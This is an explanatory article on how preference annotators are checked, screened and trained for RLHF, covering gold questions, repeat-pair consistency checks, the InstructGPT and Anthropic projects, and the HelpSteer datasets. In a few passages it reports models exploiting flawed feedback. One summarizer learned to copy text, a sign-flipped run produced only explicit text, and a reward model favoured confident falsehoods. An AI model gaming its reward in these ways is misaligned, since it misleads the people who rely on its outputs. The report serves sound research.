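Many preference pairs have no right answer to put in an answer key. For example, one HelpSteer prompt is "What is the history of the bed?", and both responses go from simple early platforms to ornate medieval beds to modern adjustable ones. If careful annotators split evenly on such a pair, a careful annotator is no more likely to match the key than one who flips a coin.

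Careful annotators can still fail when the split is less even. Suppose they divide 70–30 on every gold pair and the key records the majority's choice. A careful annotator will match the key 70% of the time on average, so she has about a 39% chance of failing the 20-question test and being removed for ordinary differences in taste.

Gold questions drawn only from pairs on which nearly everyone agrees are mostly easy. An annotator who gets 98% of the easy pairs right and 60% of the mathematical pairs will almost certainly pass. Scale AI acknowledges that requiring consensus made its benchmarks unrepresentative of its tasks overall. It accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and unqualified annotators while allowing for differences in taste.

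Answers written by researchers can cover harder pairs, but they also reflect the researchers' preferences. OpenAI's entry test for InstructGPT annotators, for example, compared candidates' labels with the researchers' own. If the researchers like short answers, an annotator who notices this can raise her score without judging better. That is harmless when the guidelines ask for short answers, but on the necklace question, such a test only selects people who agree with the researchers. It is better to use gold questions that can be settled by facts or the guidelines, and to have experts write the hard ones for subjects such as mathematics.

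### Checking against an expert or against the annotator herself

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the difficulty with an annotator who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When she is careful, she chooses response A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A. The company buying the labels sees her choices but not η. It wants to distinguish, say, an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs from one who is careful on 80% or fewer.

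One way is to have an expert label a random sample of the same pairs. If the expert chooses A with probability q, the two agree with probability

agreement = (1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

For a sample, c is the average over its pairs. When p is close to 0.5, c is close to zero, and the annotator agrees with the expert about half the time however careful she is. Suppose 75% of people prefer A on each pair and the expert always chooses A, so that c is 0.5. An annotator who is careful on every pair then agrees with the expert on 75% of pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees with the expert on 70%. It takes about 860 pairs to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

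Liu, Wang and colleagues propose measuring the annotator's test-retest consistency instead, by showing her some pairs twice. They call this self-consistency monitoring. Even a careful annotator may change her mind, so they assume that she contradicts herself with probability δ/2. The chance that her two labels match is

agreement = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This formula contains neither p nor q, so close pairs do not weaken the test. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator gives the same label both times on 99% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so on about 89%. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish the two annotators. A repeated pair is more informative than an expert's label whenever 1 − δ is larger than c.

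Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated the lowest error rate that any test based on inspecting single labels could achieve, even if the inspector knew the true value of p for every pair. On three datasets with many close pairs (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reaching a reasonable error rate required inspecting 100 to 500 labels per annotator. Skywork, a fourth dataset, required far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that can afford this could pay the experts to do the labeling instead.

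These results depend heavily on the assumption that careless annotators answer at random. Repeated pairs can't catch someone who always picks the longer response, has misread the guidelines or remembers their first answer. The advantage of repeats also depends on δ being small. The calculations use several values of δ, but anyone running a project would have to measure it, for example by having trusted annotators judge the same pairs weeks apart.

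Repeated pairs also have less of an advantage when the project chooses its gold questions well. A gold question is equivalent to an expert who always gives the same answer, so q is 1. If 99% of careful annotators choose that answer, c is 0.98, and the expected scores are 99% and 89%, the same as with repeated pairs. Expert inspection is weak in this model because random sampling includes close pairs. Gold questions can also expose a consistent shortcut, as Scale AI's did after it added the right benchmarks. Repeated pairs don't need a right answer, so it seems sensible to use both.

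### Which pairs make good gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to the choice of gold questions. In its model, the company estimates how careful an annotator is from her answers to n gold questions, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The gold questions must therefore have certain answers, because otherwise a low score could reflect an honest difference of opinion. They must also look like the other questions, or annotators will take care only over the gold ones.

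To find such pairs, the researchers use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each response. They keep the pairs for which this probability is closest to 0 or 1, and suggest having human experts review them. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model was in over 90% agreement with the recorded labels for the 10% of pairs it was most confident about. Some of the answers could still be wrong, so the expert review is worth paying for. The gold questions may also reflect the reward model's own biases. If it has learned to favor long responses, many of its most confident pairs may be ones where the longer response won, and annotators with the same bias will pass.

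Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the method with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each annotator read nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and chose the safer response in each. For half of the annotators, two of the pairs were gold questions selected by the reward model. The other half saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on the check. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs:

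| Type of check | Passed the check | Failed at least one question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated the annotators somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. One answer out of seven is worth about 14 percentage points, so the gap between those who passed and those who failed was less than one answer per person in both groups. The advantage of gold questions over instructions was about 0.3 of an answer, which could easily be due to chance with 45 people in each group. The instructions were also an odd test. One prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the added sentence tells annotators to select the response that explains how. Someone who followed the main instruction to pick the safer response would have failed.

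The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers chose pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with the recorded label. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether passing two easy questions predicts good judgment on difficult pairs.

### Annotators who aim for the pass mark

The error rates for 20 and 80 questions assume that an annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on the test. Under that assumption, errors fall quickly as the test gets longer, and the 80% annotator's risk of failing drops from 8.7% to about 1.1%. But an annotator who knows the pass mark can adjust her effort. If she is well above the mark, she is almost certain to get the bonus on a long test, so she can be a little less careful. A longer test also lets her accuracy fall closer to the mark without much risk of losing the bonus.

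Liu, Cai and colleagues show that, in their model, the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions reduces it by a little over half. A longer test still helps, because it brings the annotator's effort closer to the level the company has chosen. A company that wants 80% accuracy therefore needs a pass mark near 80%, rather than a mark of 70% that it expects people to stay well above. It also needs enough questions that honest annotators don't often fail by bad luck.

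### Estimating quality without gold answers

Chat assistants sometimes show users two responses and ask which they prefer. These users often know more about their own questions than hired annotators do, but the company can't insert gold questions into their conversations or ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of unequal quality. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random.

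Let μ be the rate at which fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and η the share of comparisons on which a given user pays attention. If she otherwise picks at random, then

rate of choosing the stronger model = 0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user chooses the stronger model 62% of the time. Then η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. But one user's record is rarely long enough to estimate η precisely. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on the 62% is about 13 points either way, so η could be almost anything. If μ were 0.98, a half-attentive user would choose the stronger model 74% of the time, and 50 comparisons would place η roughly between 0.25 and 0.75.

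Cai and Li pool short records across users to extract more information from them. Their method, like Dawid-Skene, alternates between two steps until the results converge. It estimates each user's η from her choices and a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, then revises the guess to fit those estimates. It needs only one label per pair, unlike Dawid-Skene.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices and the rest were random. In four experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, once on all the labels and once on labels from the 80% of users whom the method rated most attentive. Filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When the two responses came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, filtering left the win rate at 59%.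 Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

Because the simulated users follow the formula exactly, these results show that the method works if its assumptions hold. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They estimate it for several pairs of models and find that it varies by no more than about 0.05 across three datasets. But these estimates are averages over 20,000 prompts judged by a reward model, and one user's prompts may be quite different. Someone who mostly asks simple questions, on which the weaker model does nearly as well, might have a μ of 0.6. If she is fully attentive, she will choose the stronger model 60% of the time, and a company that assumes a μ of 0.74 will estimate her η at 0.42.

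More data from her won't correct this, because different combinations of μ and η predict the same choices. A μ of 0.6 with full attention and a μ of 1 with 20% attention both give a rate of 60%. The company needs outside information about μ, and Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or using the content of their prompts.

They also assume that each user is equally attentive on every prompt, though they acknowledge that people may read long responses less carefully. A user who reads short answers closely and skims long ones gets one score for both, so filtering by user either keeps her careless labels or discards her careful ones.

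Real users may also be careless in ways that aren't random. If the stronger model writes the longer response 80% of the time, a user who always picks the longer one will pick the stronger model 80% of the time. A fully attentive user picks it only 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), so the method will rate the careless user as highly attentive. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will get a low score, and the filter will probably remove her labels along with the random ones.

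## Screening and onboarding: reports from InstructGPT and similar projects

Gold questions catch an annotator's mistakes only after she has started work. Most projects also try to prevent mistakes by testing applicants (screening) and training those they accept (onboarding). Most public information about these practices comes from developers' own reports, and the most detailed ones are from OpenAI.

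### Annotators who rewarded copying

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI relied on Scale AI's benchmark tasks and had little direct contact with the annotators. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave Scale AI short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. In one task, annotators chose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. The instructions described a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying.

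After training on 60,000 of these labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the model's.

Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before the training, so they suggested that copying may simply have been the easiest way for the model to be accurate. They also suspected that some annotators checked mainly for copying because it was quick, and concluded that the annotators had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers intended.

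Two of the researchers also labeled a sample of the comparisons. On Reddit posts, they chose the same summary as best 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their agreement with the annotators was much lower. The paper reports it as 46% in the main text but as 38% in an appendix table, where 46% is the annotators' agreement with each other.

The lack of contact also mattered during one training run, when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers were asleep. The researchers later suggested giving every annotator a way to halt training, like the cord any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

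### Closer contact with annotators

A year later, a team with many of the same members returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected labels in large batches instead of while the model was training, which left time for checks. They also took over much of the work of preparing annotators.

The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few annotators, talked through disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers.

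During the main work, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Other annotators also judged between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons, and the researchers could show annotators where they differed from the rest. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours. OpenAI paid them by the hour, which reduced the temptation to take shortcuts.

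The researchers also checked whether annotators' standards changed gradually. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model. A change in how often annotators chose the model's summaries would probably have meant that their criteria had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

On a subset of the pairs, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four percentage points respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the training labels, annotators' estimated agreement with researchers was 73%.

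Comparing these figures with the 2019 ones requires a correction for chance, because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four. Under the kappa formula, with chance rates of 25% for 2019 and 50% for 2020, agreement among the researchers was nearly unchanged, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Their agreement with annotators rose to 0.54 from either 0.17 or 0.28, depending on which of the two published figures is right. Part of this rise may be due to the scoring, because the 2020 figure excludes comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

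Annotators also became less favorable to copying, at least on Reddit posts. In 2019 they preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly. On news articles, the better-trained 2020 annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked this result and generally agreed with it, so some of the 2019 preference for copying may have been sound judgment. The change on Reddit posts may not be due to training alone, because the 2020 project also used a filtered set of posts and shorter summaries.

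Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion apparently resolves much of the disagreement, though people may also give way to a confident colleague. This result is the paper's best evidence that the feedback and the chat room help, but it comes from the researchers rather than the annotators.

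Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing the labels of annotators with poorer agreement, which did not help the reward model. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still worth keeping, as the arithmetic for random errors would predict. However, all the annotators had already gone through the training, so the result is better evidence about making a threshold stricter than about having one at all.

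### InstructGPT's entry test

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding, the detailed instructions and the chat room. The prompts were much more varied than Reddit posts, and some were about controversial subjects. OpenAI wanted annotators who would recognize harmful responses and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork, and kept the team small so researchers could stay in close touch with annotators who did the work full-time.

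Applicants completed four exercises:

| Exercise | Measure | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flag prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' flags | 75% |
| Rank several responses to a prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Write responses to sensitive prompts that call for nuance | Average score from the researchers, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
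| Name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | The applicant's own assessment | None |

OpenAI included the fourth exercise because it wanted a team that could cover many kinds of sensitive content but could not legally choose contractors by demographic group. The exercise had no objective score, so the researchers made the final selection subjectively, from anonymized results.

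The cutoff for rankings was demanding. In the summary project, researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test. A short test would also be imprecise. With 50 independent comparisons, the measured agreement rate of an applicant whose true rate was 75% would have a standard error of about six points and would fall below the cutoff nearly half the time, so it was sensible to treat the cutoff as a guide.

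Only the ranking exercise resembled preference labeling. The other three concerned sensitive content, so much of the test had little to do with label noise on ordinary prompts. An applicant who wrote excellent replies to distressing questions could still judge code poorly.

Annotators were told to skip a prompt if they couldn't tell what the user wanted, and generally also if they lacked the expertise to judge the responses. Both rules probably helped, because they replaced near-random labels with no label. Most comparisons went to a single annotator to save money, so a bad label would usually have gone unnoticed.

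Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey, and all agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Yet the training annotators agreed with each other on only about 73% of labels. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, but some may come from annotators interpreting the same instructions differently, even if they found them clear.

### Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

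OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project, partly to correct confusing passages and partly because the researchers better understood what they wanted to measure. Annotators initially marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", which took too much guesswork about how someone might use the text. The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

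The most important instruction covered what to prioritize when helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse, and they left these to later work.

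As an exception, the instructions for the final evaluations let annotators prefer a slightly less truthful or slightly less harmless response if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice or loan applications. If two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators were to ask which was more likely to harm the user, and to record a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

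Suppose a user asks for an advertisement saying that a vitamin pill cures colds. One response is a lively advertisement that makes the claim, and the other is a duller one that leaves it out. The rule for training labels favors the lively advertisement because it does what the user asked. The rule for the final evaluations favors the duller one because the lively one's main point is a false claim about health. An annotator could apply both rules correctly and give the same pair opposite labels.

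Changing a rule like this partway through label collection creates apparent noise. If a third of the labels on such pairs follow the old rule and the rest follow the new one, the reward model is trained on a 67 to 33 split and learns a gap of ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7. Neither set of instructions implies such a weak preference. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in all the training labels, but the project made smaller revisions to the instructions along the way. Recording the guideline version for each label would let a team separate the effects of revisions from labeler noise.

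Instructions can also cause problems when annotators follow them faithfully. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first, which contributed to a model that usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. They call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. They also told annotators to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. Better onboarding would have made annotators apply it more consistently, which might have made the hedging worse.

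### Agreement with and without the test

Annotators who skipped InstructGPT's entry test agreed with each other more often (77.3%) than those who passed it (72.6%). The gap is too large to be sampling error, but it isn't good evidence against screening. OpenAI hired the unscreened annotators from the same vendors to test whether InstructGPT would please people who had produced none of its training labels, so they may have judged a different and easier mix of responses. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the annotators and the pairs, and a change in the mix could easily produce a gap of five points.

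The second group of annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. OpenAI also divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of labels from the four training groups and 69.6% of labels from the group left out. The small drop suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the annotators shared. But the experiment included only the project's own annotators, so it can't show whether the applicants OpenAI rejected would have labeled differently.

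### Lighter selection at Anthropic

Anthropic took a more relaxed approach. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had annotators hold conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Most of the data came from annotators in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers reviewed the work of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and conversations were easier to assess than labels.

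Anthropic's researchers didn't select annotators for agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, the annotators agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.26, roughly half the figure for the 2020 summary project. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Conversations may also be harder to judge than summaries, so lighter selection may not explain the whole difference.

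The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained on the annotators' labels. This may be because many of the annotators' errors were random and averaged out in training, which is roughly what Anthropic had hoped for.

The approach worked less well for errors that annotators had in common. The researchers told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model similarly showed a strong preference for a fluent explanation of American elections that got the number of electors wrong over an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues point out that a person wrote this example and that the model had trained only on text from other models, so careless annotators may not be to blame.

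### A staged test on Mechanical Turk

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested Mechanical Turk annotators in stages and recorded how many passed each stage. The task was to rate summaries one at a time, not to choose between them. Only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99% could apply.

Applicants studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as grammaticality and faithfulness to the source, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged whether each of three summaries had each quality, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. The researchers also included an attention check, a highlighted sentence near the end with instructions to ignore the task and select particular answers. Applicants who passed this check and made no more than one mistake could go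 on to an hour-long task, in which they rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important information.

| Stage | Annotators remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first test | 200 | 100% |
| Passed the attention check | 138 | 69% |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 | 13% |
| Started the long task | 19 | 9.5% |
| Finished the long task | 12 | 6% |

The process cost $514, or about $43 for each annotator found. It probably rejected many capable people. If all 18 judgments on the first test counted, someone who agreed with the researchers on 90% of judgments would have had only about a 45% chance of passing. The long task tested stamina, since anyone who finished it qualified regardless of their ratings. The first test paid only about $2 an hour, which may be one reason so many applicants didn't read carefully.

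The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. On the first test, alpha averaged 0.25 for all applicants and 0.41 without those who had failed the attention check. Both figures come from the same test, so they are stronger evidence for the effect of removing inattentive applicants than a comparison between projects would be.

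Further selection had a less certain effect. On the long task, alpha was 0.44 for the four annotators with perfect scores on the first test and 0.36 for the eight who had made one mistake, but these groups are too small to conclude much from. Three language researchers did the same task, and the highest kappa between any two of them was 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the most consistent pair of annotators. This comparison is biased in the annotators' favor, because their highest kappa comes from 66 possible pairs and the researchers' from only three.

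Zhang and colleagues also compared the selected annotators with experts on a subset of the data. The selection process had found annotators who agreed with each other, but they matched the experts less closely than the researchers had expected. The researchers concluded that the annotators needed more training in correctness.

### Disclosures since 2023

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta screened its annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, lists the tests. Candidates answered questions on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, responded to sensitive questions, graded existing responses and wrote their own. Grading is close to preference labeling, but according to the survey, the tests were for people who wrote example answers, and Meta may not have used the same tests for preference annotators. The survey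 found neither the number of annotators nor their demographics.

Developers have disclosed little more recently. *Decoding Alignment* found nothing further about how annotators were selected in Meta's later work. This secrecy is understandable if, as Lambert reports, the leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, but it means the best public descriptions of screening concern models several generations old. The reports on the HelpSteer datasets are more open and describe the training annotators received before they started.

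*PLLuM* (2025), a Polish consortium's report on its family of Polish language models, also describes how annotators were prepared for its preference dataset, for which annotation began in September 2024. Outside annotators first completed a qualification task. Everyone then rated and ranked 100 items with trusted labels, received an individual report on their errors, and discussed difficult cases as a group. Only those who agreed closely enough with the experts went on to the actual annotation. A hundred items is enough to separate good annotators from poor ones fairly reliably, and the feedback resembles what OpenAI did in 2020. The report says this preparation helped produce high agreement, but it doesn't compare annotators who went through it with those who didn't.

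### Missing control groups

None of these developers ran the experiment that would show how much screening helps. A project could admit a random sample of the applicants who failed its test, onboard them like everyone else, and have both groups judge the same pairs. It could then compare their accuracy on questions that had trusted answers and were not in the test. Testing onboarding would require a similar split, with some annotators starting work after reading only the guidelines. Either experiment would be imprecise with a team the size of InstructGPT's, but pooling several projects would help.

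Comparisons between the projects can't replace these experiments. Between 2019 and 2020, OpenAI changed the number of summaries in each comparison, the posts, the models that wrote the summaries, the timing of the checks and the annotator training. Training and feedback probably account for some of the improvement in agreement with researchers, but we can't tell how much from the reports.

### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

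Agreement with the researchers is also a questionable measure of success when a project has used it to choose its annotators. Suppose half the pairs in an entry test have a clearly better response, and the other half pair a short answer with an equally good long one. The researchers prefer short answers. A careful applicant who shares that preference matches them on 95% of the clear pairs and 80% of the others, or 87.5% overall. A careful applicant who prefers long answers matches them on 95% of the clear pairs but only 20% of the others, or 57.5% overall.

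Two equally careful applicants can fall on opposite sides of a 75% cutoff if one shares the researchers' taste and the other likes long answers. An applicant who shares the researchers' taste but carelessly guesses on half of the pairs will score about 69%, well above the careful applicant who likes long answers.

If 60% of careful applicants like short answers and 40% like long ones, two chosen at random will agree on about 51% of the pairs that differ only in length. Two who both like short answers will agree on 68%. A cutoff that admits only applicants who like short answers raises agreement on these pairs by 17 points, but the reward model no longer learns that many people like long answers.

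Unlike the earlier exercises, InstructGPT's fourth was meant to bring in people familiar with different cultural groups. The team was still unrepresentative of the public. Of the 19 annotators who answered the survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not represent everyone the model would affect, and suggest that for text about a minority group, a project might give more weight to annotators from that group.

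A developer can argue that an assistant needs one consistent specification. When annotators apply different standards, the reward model learns a compromise that nobody chose, and it may be better for the people responsible for the product to decide how it should behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves, and cites InstructGPT's entry test as an example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. Under the extension model, a developer can reject an applicant who likes long answers for the same reason a publisher can reject a copy editor who won't follow the house style.

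The reply is convincing where the developer has decided what it wants. If OpenAI wants short answers, it can say so in the guidelines, and most careful annotators who prefer long ones will be able to follow the rule. An entry test should then measure whether applicants apply the written rules after they have had a chance to learn them. Selecting people whose instincts match the researchers' also produces consistent labels, but it leaves the specification unwritten, so users can't read it and the developer can't easily revise it. The researchers may not share a single specification either, since OpenAI's own researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the summaries until they discussed them.

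## Rating several attributes: reports from the HelpSteer datasets

A developer that knows what qualities it wants in a response can have annotators score each one. NVIDIA did this in a series of public datasets called HelpSteer, for which Scale AI supplied most of the annotators. NVIDIA's reports on the datasets also show how much annotators agreed before and after the researchers discarded the labels that disagreed most.

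### Five scores for each response

Earlier preference datasets recorded which response won but not why. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, argued that a reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward length, because longer responses often win. Their annotators instead gave each response five scores from 0 to 4:

| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the point of the request | Does exactly what the user was hoping for |
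| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | Nothing false and no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and free of contradictions |
| Complexity | A child could understand it | Reads like the work of an expert |
| Verbosity | Nothing beyond what the user asked for | Particularly long or detailed for the request |

Complexity and verbosity describe a response without grading it, so a 4 is no better than a 0. Verbosity also depends on the prompt. For a yes-or-no question, a one-word answer is succinct, while one that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. The guidelines also defined the levels between 0 and 4. For example, a response with a correctness score of 3 may leave out a little but contains nothing misleading, while a 2 mixes correct and incorrect information.

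One example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. The paragraph explains that doctors associate short-wavelength light with eye damage, and that computer and television screens give off more blue light than other electronics. One response just repeats the paragraph's first sentence, which says that blue light occurs naturally. Another covers both the eye damage and the screens:

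| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarizes the paragraph | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A preference label would record only that the second response won. Because that response is also longer, training on the label could push a reward model slightly toward favoring length. From the separate scores, the model can learn that the shorter response was just as coherent and lost because of its content.

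Separate scores might also make annotators less likely to reward length under helpfulness, because they can record it under verbosity. And developers can adjust for length afterwards. The reward model learns to predict all five scores, and the developer decides how to combine them. For one reward model the following year, NVIDIA used

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.40 × verbosity

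The later guidelines include a prompt that asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 on the five attributes. The same answer written as a full sentence gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. Their weighted totals are 7.6 and 6.7, and without the verbosity term the gap would shrink from 0.9 to 0.1.

If annotators give every long response half a point too much for helpfulness, the reward model will learn to predict the inflated scores. A negative weight on verbosity can cancel this bias, but only if the developer knows roughly how large it is.

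### One annotation per response

For the first dataset, an NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 annotators in the United States rated each response on its own, which takes four judgments per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take six. Applicants took preliminary tests, including one of English proficiency, and then a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation. The finished dataset contains 37,120 rated responses.

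Only one annotator scored each response, so the dataset has no measure of agreement between annotators. Helpfulness correlated most strongly with correctness (0.85), followed by coherence (0.63), verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). Wang and colleagues report that these four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, but correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525 squared). The other three scores therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once correctness is known.

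### HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five attributes but changed most of the procedure. Their early experiments suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, so at least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which suggests that about one in five needed the extra two.

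The project grew to about 1,000 annotators. They rated two responses to each prompt, one after the other, and the researchers found that this made the scores better calibrated. It also made careless work easier to spot, such as giving a good response and a terrible one the same score. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. The researchers removed prompts that contained code because the annotators weren't programmers and would have had to guess.

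During the project, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. For instance, annotators had been unsure whether coherence covered earlier turns of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Under the final guidelines, a response that declines a task for lack of internet access should score higher than one that makes up facts.

Scale AI again had at least two people review each annotation. It also removed the work of annotators it no longer trusted or who consistently disagreed with others. When a response had more than three annotations, the researchers kept the three that agreed most. As a last step, they dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the data. The quadratic-weighted kappas rose at each stage:

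| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the last filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The largest increases came between the first two rows, when the project clarified the guidelines, reviewed the work, removed annotators and selected the closest three annotations. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of each change separately, so the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is weak evidence that clearer guidelines help. The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 comes entirely from the filter, not from better judgment by annotators.

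About half of the annotations did not make it into the dataset. Choosing three out of an average of 3.41 annotations per response and then dropping 10% of the data would remove only about a fifth of them (3/3.41 × 0.9 = 0.79 kept), so most of the loss seems to have come from the reviews and the removal of annotators. The dataset contains about 64,000 annotations (three for each of 21,362 responses), so NVIDIA probably collected nearly 130,000.

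The kappa for helpfulness is much higher than Zhang and colleagues' 0.389 for HelpSteer2 preferences, partly because a difference between two scores contains the errors in both.

### Low agreement on coherence

Coherence has one of the lowest kappas in the finished dataset, which looks like a sign that annotators found it hard to judge. But the figure is low mainly because almost every response was coherent. The average score was 3.64 out of 4. If two annotators use the scale in the same way, then

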